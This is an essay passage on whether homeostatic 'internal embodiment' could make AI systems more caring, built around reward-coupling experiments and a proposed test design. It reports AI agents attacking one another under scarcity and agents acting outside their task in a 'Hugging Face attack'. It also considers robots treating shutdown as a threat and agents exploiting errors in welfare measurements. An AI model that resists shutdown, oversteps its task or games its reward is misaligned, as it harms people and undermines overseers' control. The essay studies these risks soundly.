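Some neuroscientists think that giving AI something like a body would reduce these risks. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish *external embodiment*, acting in the world, from *internal embodiment*, tracking one's own internal state. Animals regulate their temperature, energy and other conditions to survive, which is called *homeostasis*. The researchers propose giving AI systems comparable internal variables, and think this could make the systems more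 cooperative and less indifferent to others.

*Neuron* published their paper in April 2026. The University of Southern California's article about it, *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026), quotes Kadambi as saying that today's systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives". Taken literally, this is wrong, because reinforcement learning can penalise actions. Her more plausible point is that animals live with the results of their mistakes, while a language model loses nothing by giving a confident wrong answer.

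One part of the proposal is already useful engineering. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* describes robots that predict what their sensors should report after each command and treat a large difference between the predicted and actual readings as a sign of a fault. This can stop a robot with a damaged arm from continuing to work, even if the robot doesn't care about the damage or about anyone else.

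The best evidence that internal states can lead to helpful behaviour comes from Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. In their simplest simulation, two agents each have high or low energy, and only one of them, the possessor, can get food. At each step it can eat or pass food to its partner. A high energy level has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, unless that agent receives food. The possessor's reward depends on reducing its *drive*, a number that measures how far it is from its preferred state:

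reward = β × (old drive − new drive)

The drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. Yoshida and Man compared four groups of possessors. The first had no information about their partner's energy, the second could observe it, the third had a drive that included half of their partner's drive, and the fourth had both the observation and the shared drive.

Suppose the possessor has high energy and its partner has low energy. Passing food creates a 10% risk that the possessor's drive will rise by 2.94, an average loss of 0.29. Without the shared drive, the possessor gains nothing in return, even if it can clearly see its partner's need. With the shared drive, it gains half of 2.94, or 1.47, so passing food gives it a net gain of 1.18 (before multiplying by β).

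After training, agents that held the food rarely helped if they could only observe their partner's need, while those with a shared drive kept both agents supplied. Agents that had the shared drive and also observed their partner's energy learned to pass food when the partner needed it most.

### Understanding harm and caring about it

Yoshida and Man's experiment separates understanding a need from caring about it. An agent can predict which actions will hurt someone without caring enough to avoid them when they would help it reach another goal. Better understanding alone would probably not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, since many of the agents already knew they were acting outside their task.

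But the caring in the experiment came from a term that the designers put in the reward, not from having a body. They could have rewarded a bodiless agent for its partner's welfare in the same way. A robot rewarded for people's welfare would have to measure it, and training could teach the robot to exploit errors in the measurement. Yoshida and Man also had agents infer each other's energy from outward expressions, using what each agent had learned from its own energy and expressions. This assumed that both agents expressed their states in the same way, which robots and people don't.

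Bodily needs could even make a system more dangerous. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) warns that internal signals resembling self-preservation may compete with users' goals, and recommends keeping those signals separate from the policy's reward. Kadambi and colleagues propose a test that would reward agents for resting or finding food even when this conflicts with a task they have been given. A robot trained that way might treat being switched off as a threat to its stability.

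Experiments with language models give some reason for concern. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a simulated world where they needed energy and could share it or attack one another. Under extreme scarcity, larger models attacked in more than 80% of cases. The models may have been imitating stories about survival, and the simulation made attacking an option, but needing energy did not keep them from attacking.

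Ben Goertzel puts more hope in upbringing. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Joel Pitt recommend teaching ethics to AI systems through rich interaction with people, in stages that suit the systems' development. A system that shared a physical or virtual world with people could learn what hurts them in situations nobody had written down. This is a good argument that the system would understand harm, but a weaker argument that it would care. Children usually begin with some concern for others and a desire for approval, while an AI system would have to get these from its design or training.

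A fair test of these ideas would train four groups of otherwise identical agents:

- agents rewarded only for their task;
- agents also rewarded for keeping their own internal state stable;
- agents whose internal state is coupled to the welfare of simulated people;
- agents with no internal state that are rewarded directly for those people's welfare.

All four groups would first have to recognise harm equally well. The researchers would then put them in unfamiliar situations where avoiding harm meant giving something up, and sometimes tell them to shut down. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) offers a useful setting, in which language-model agents with scarce, moderate or abundant resources choose between sharing fairly, cooperating, and exploiting resources in ways that harm humans. The case for internal embodiment would be much stronger if the third group did less harm than the fourth and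 was no more likely to resist shutdown. If the two groups did equally well, the benefit would come from the reward.

Testing Goertzel's claim requires a different comparison, in which two copies of the same agent receive the same moral lessons, one by living through them with people and the other from recordings. If both then understood harm equally well but the first more often gave up reward to avoid it, that would be evidence that an agent can learn to care by sharing a world with people.
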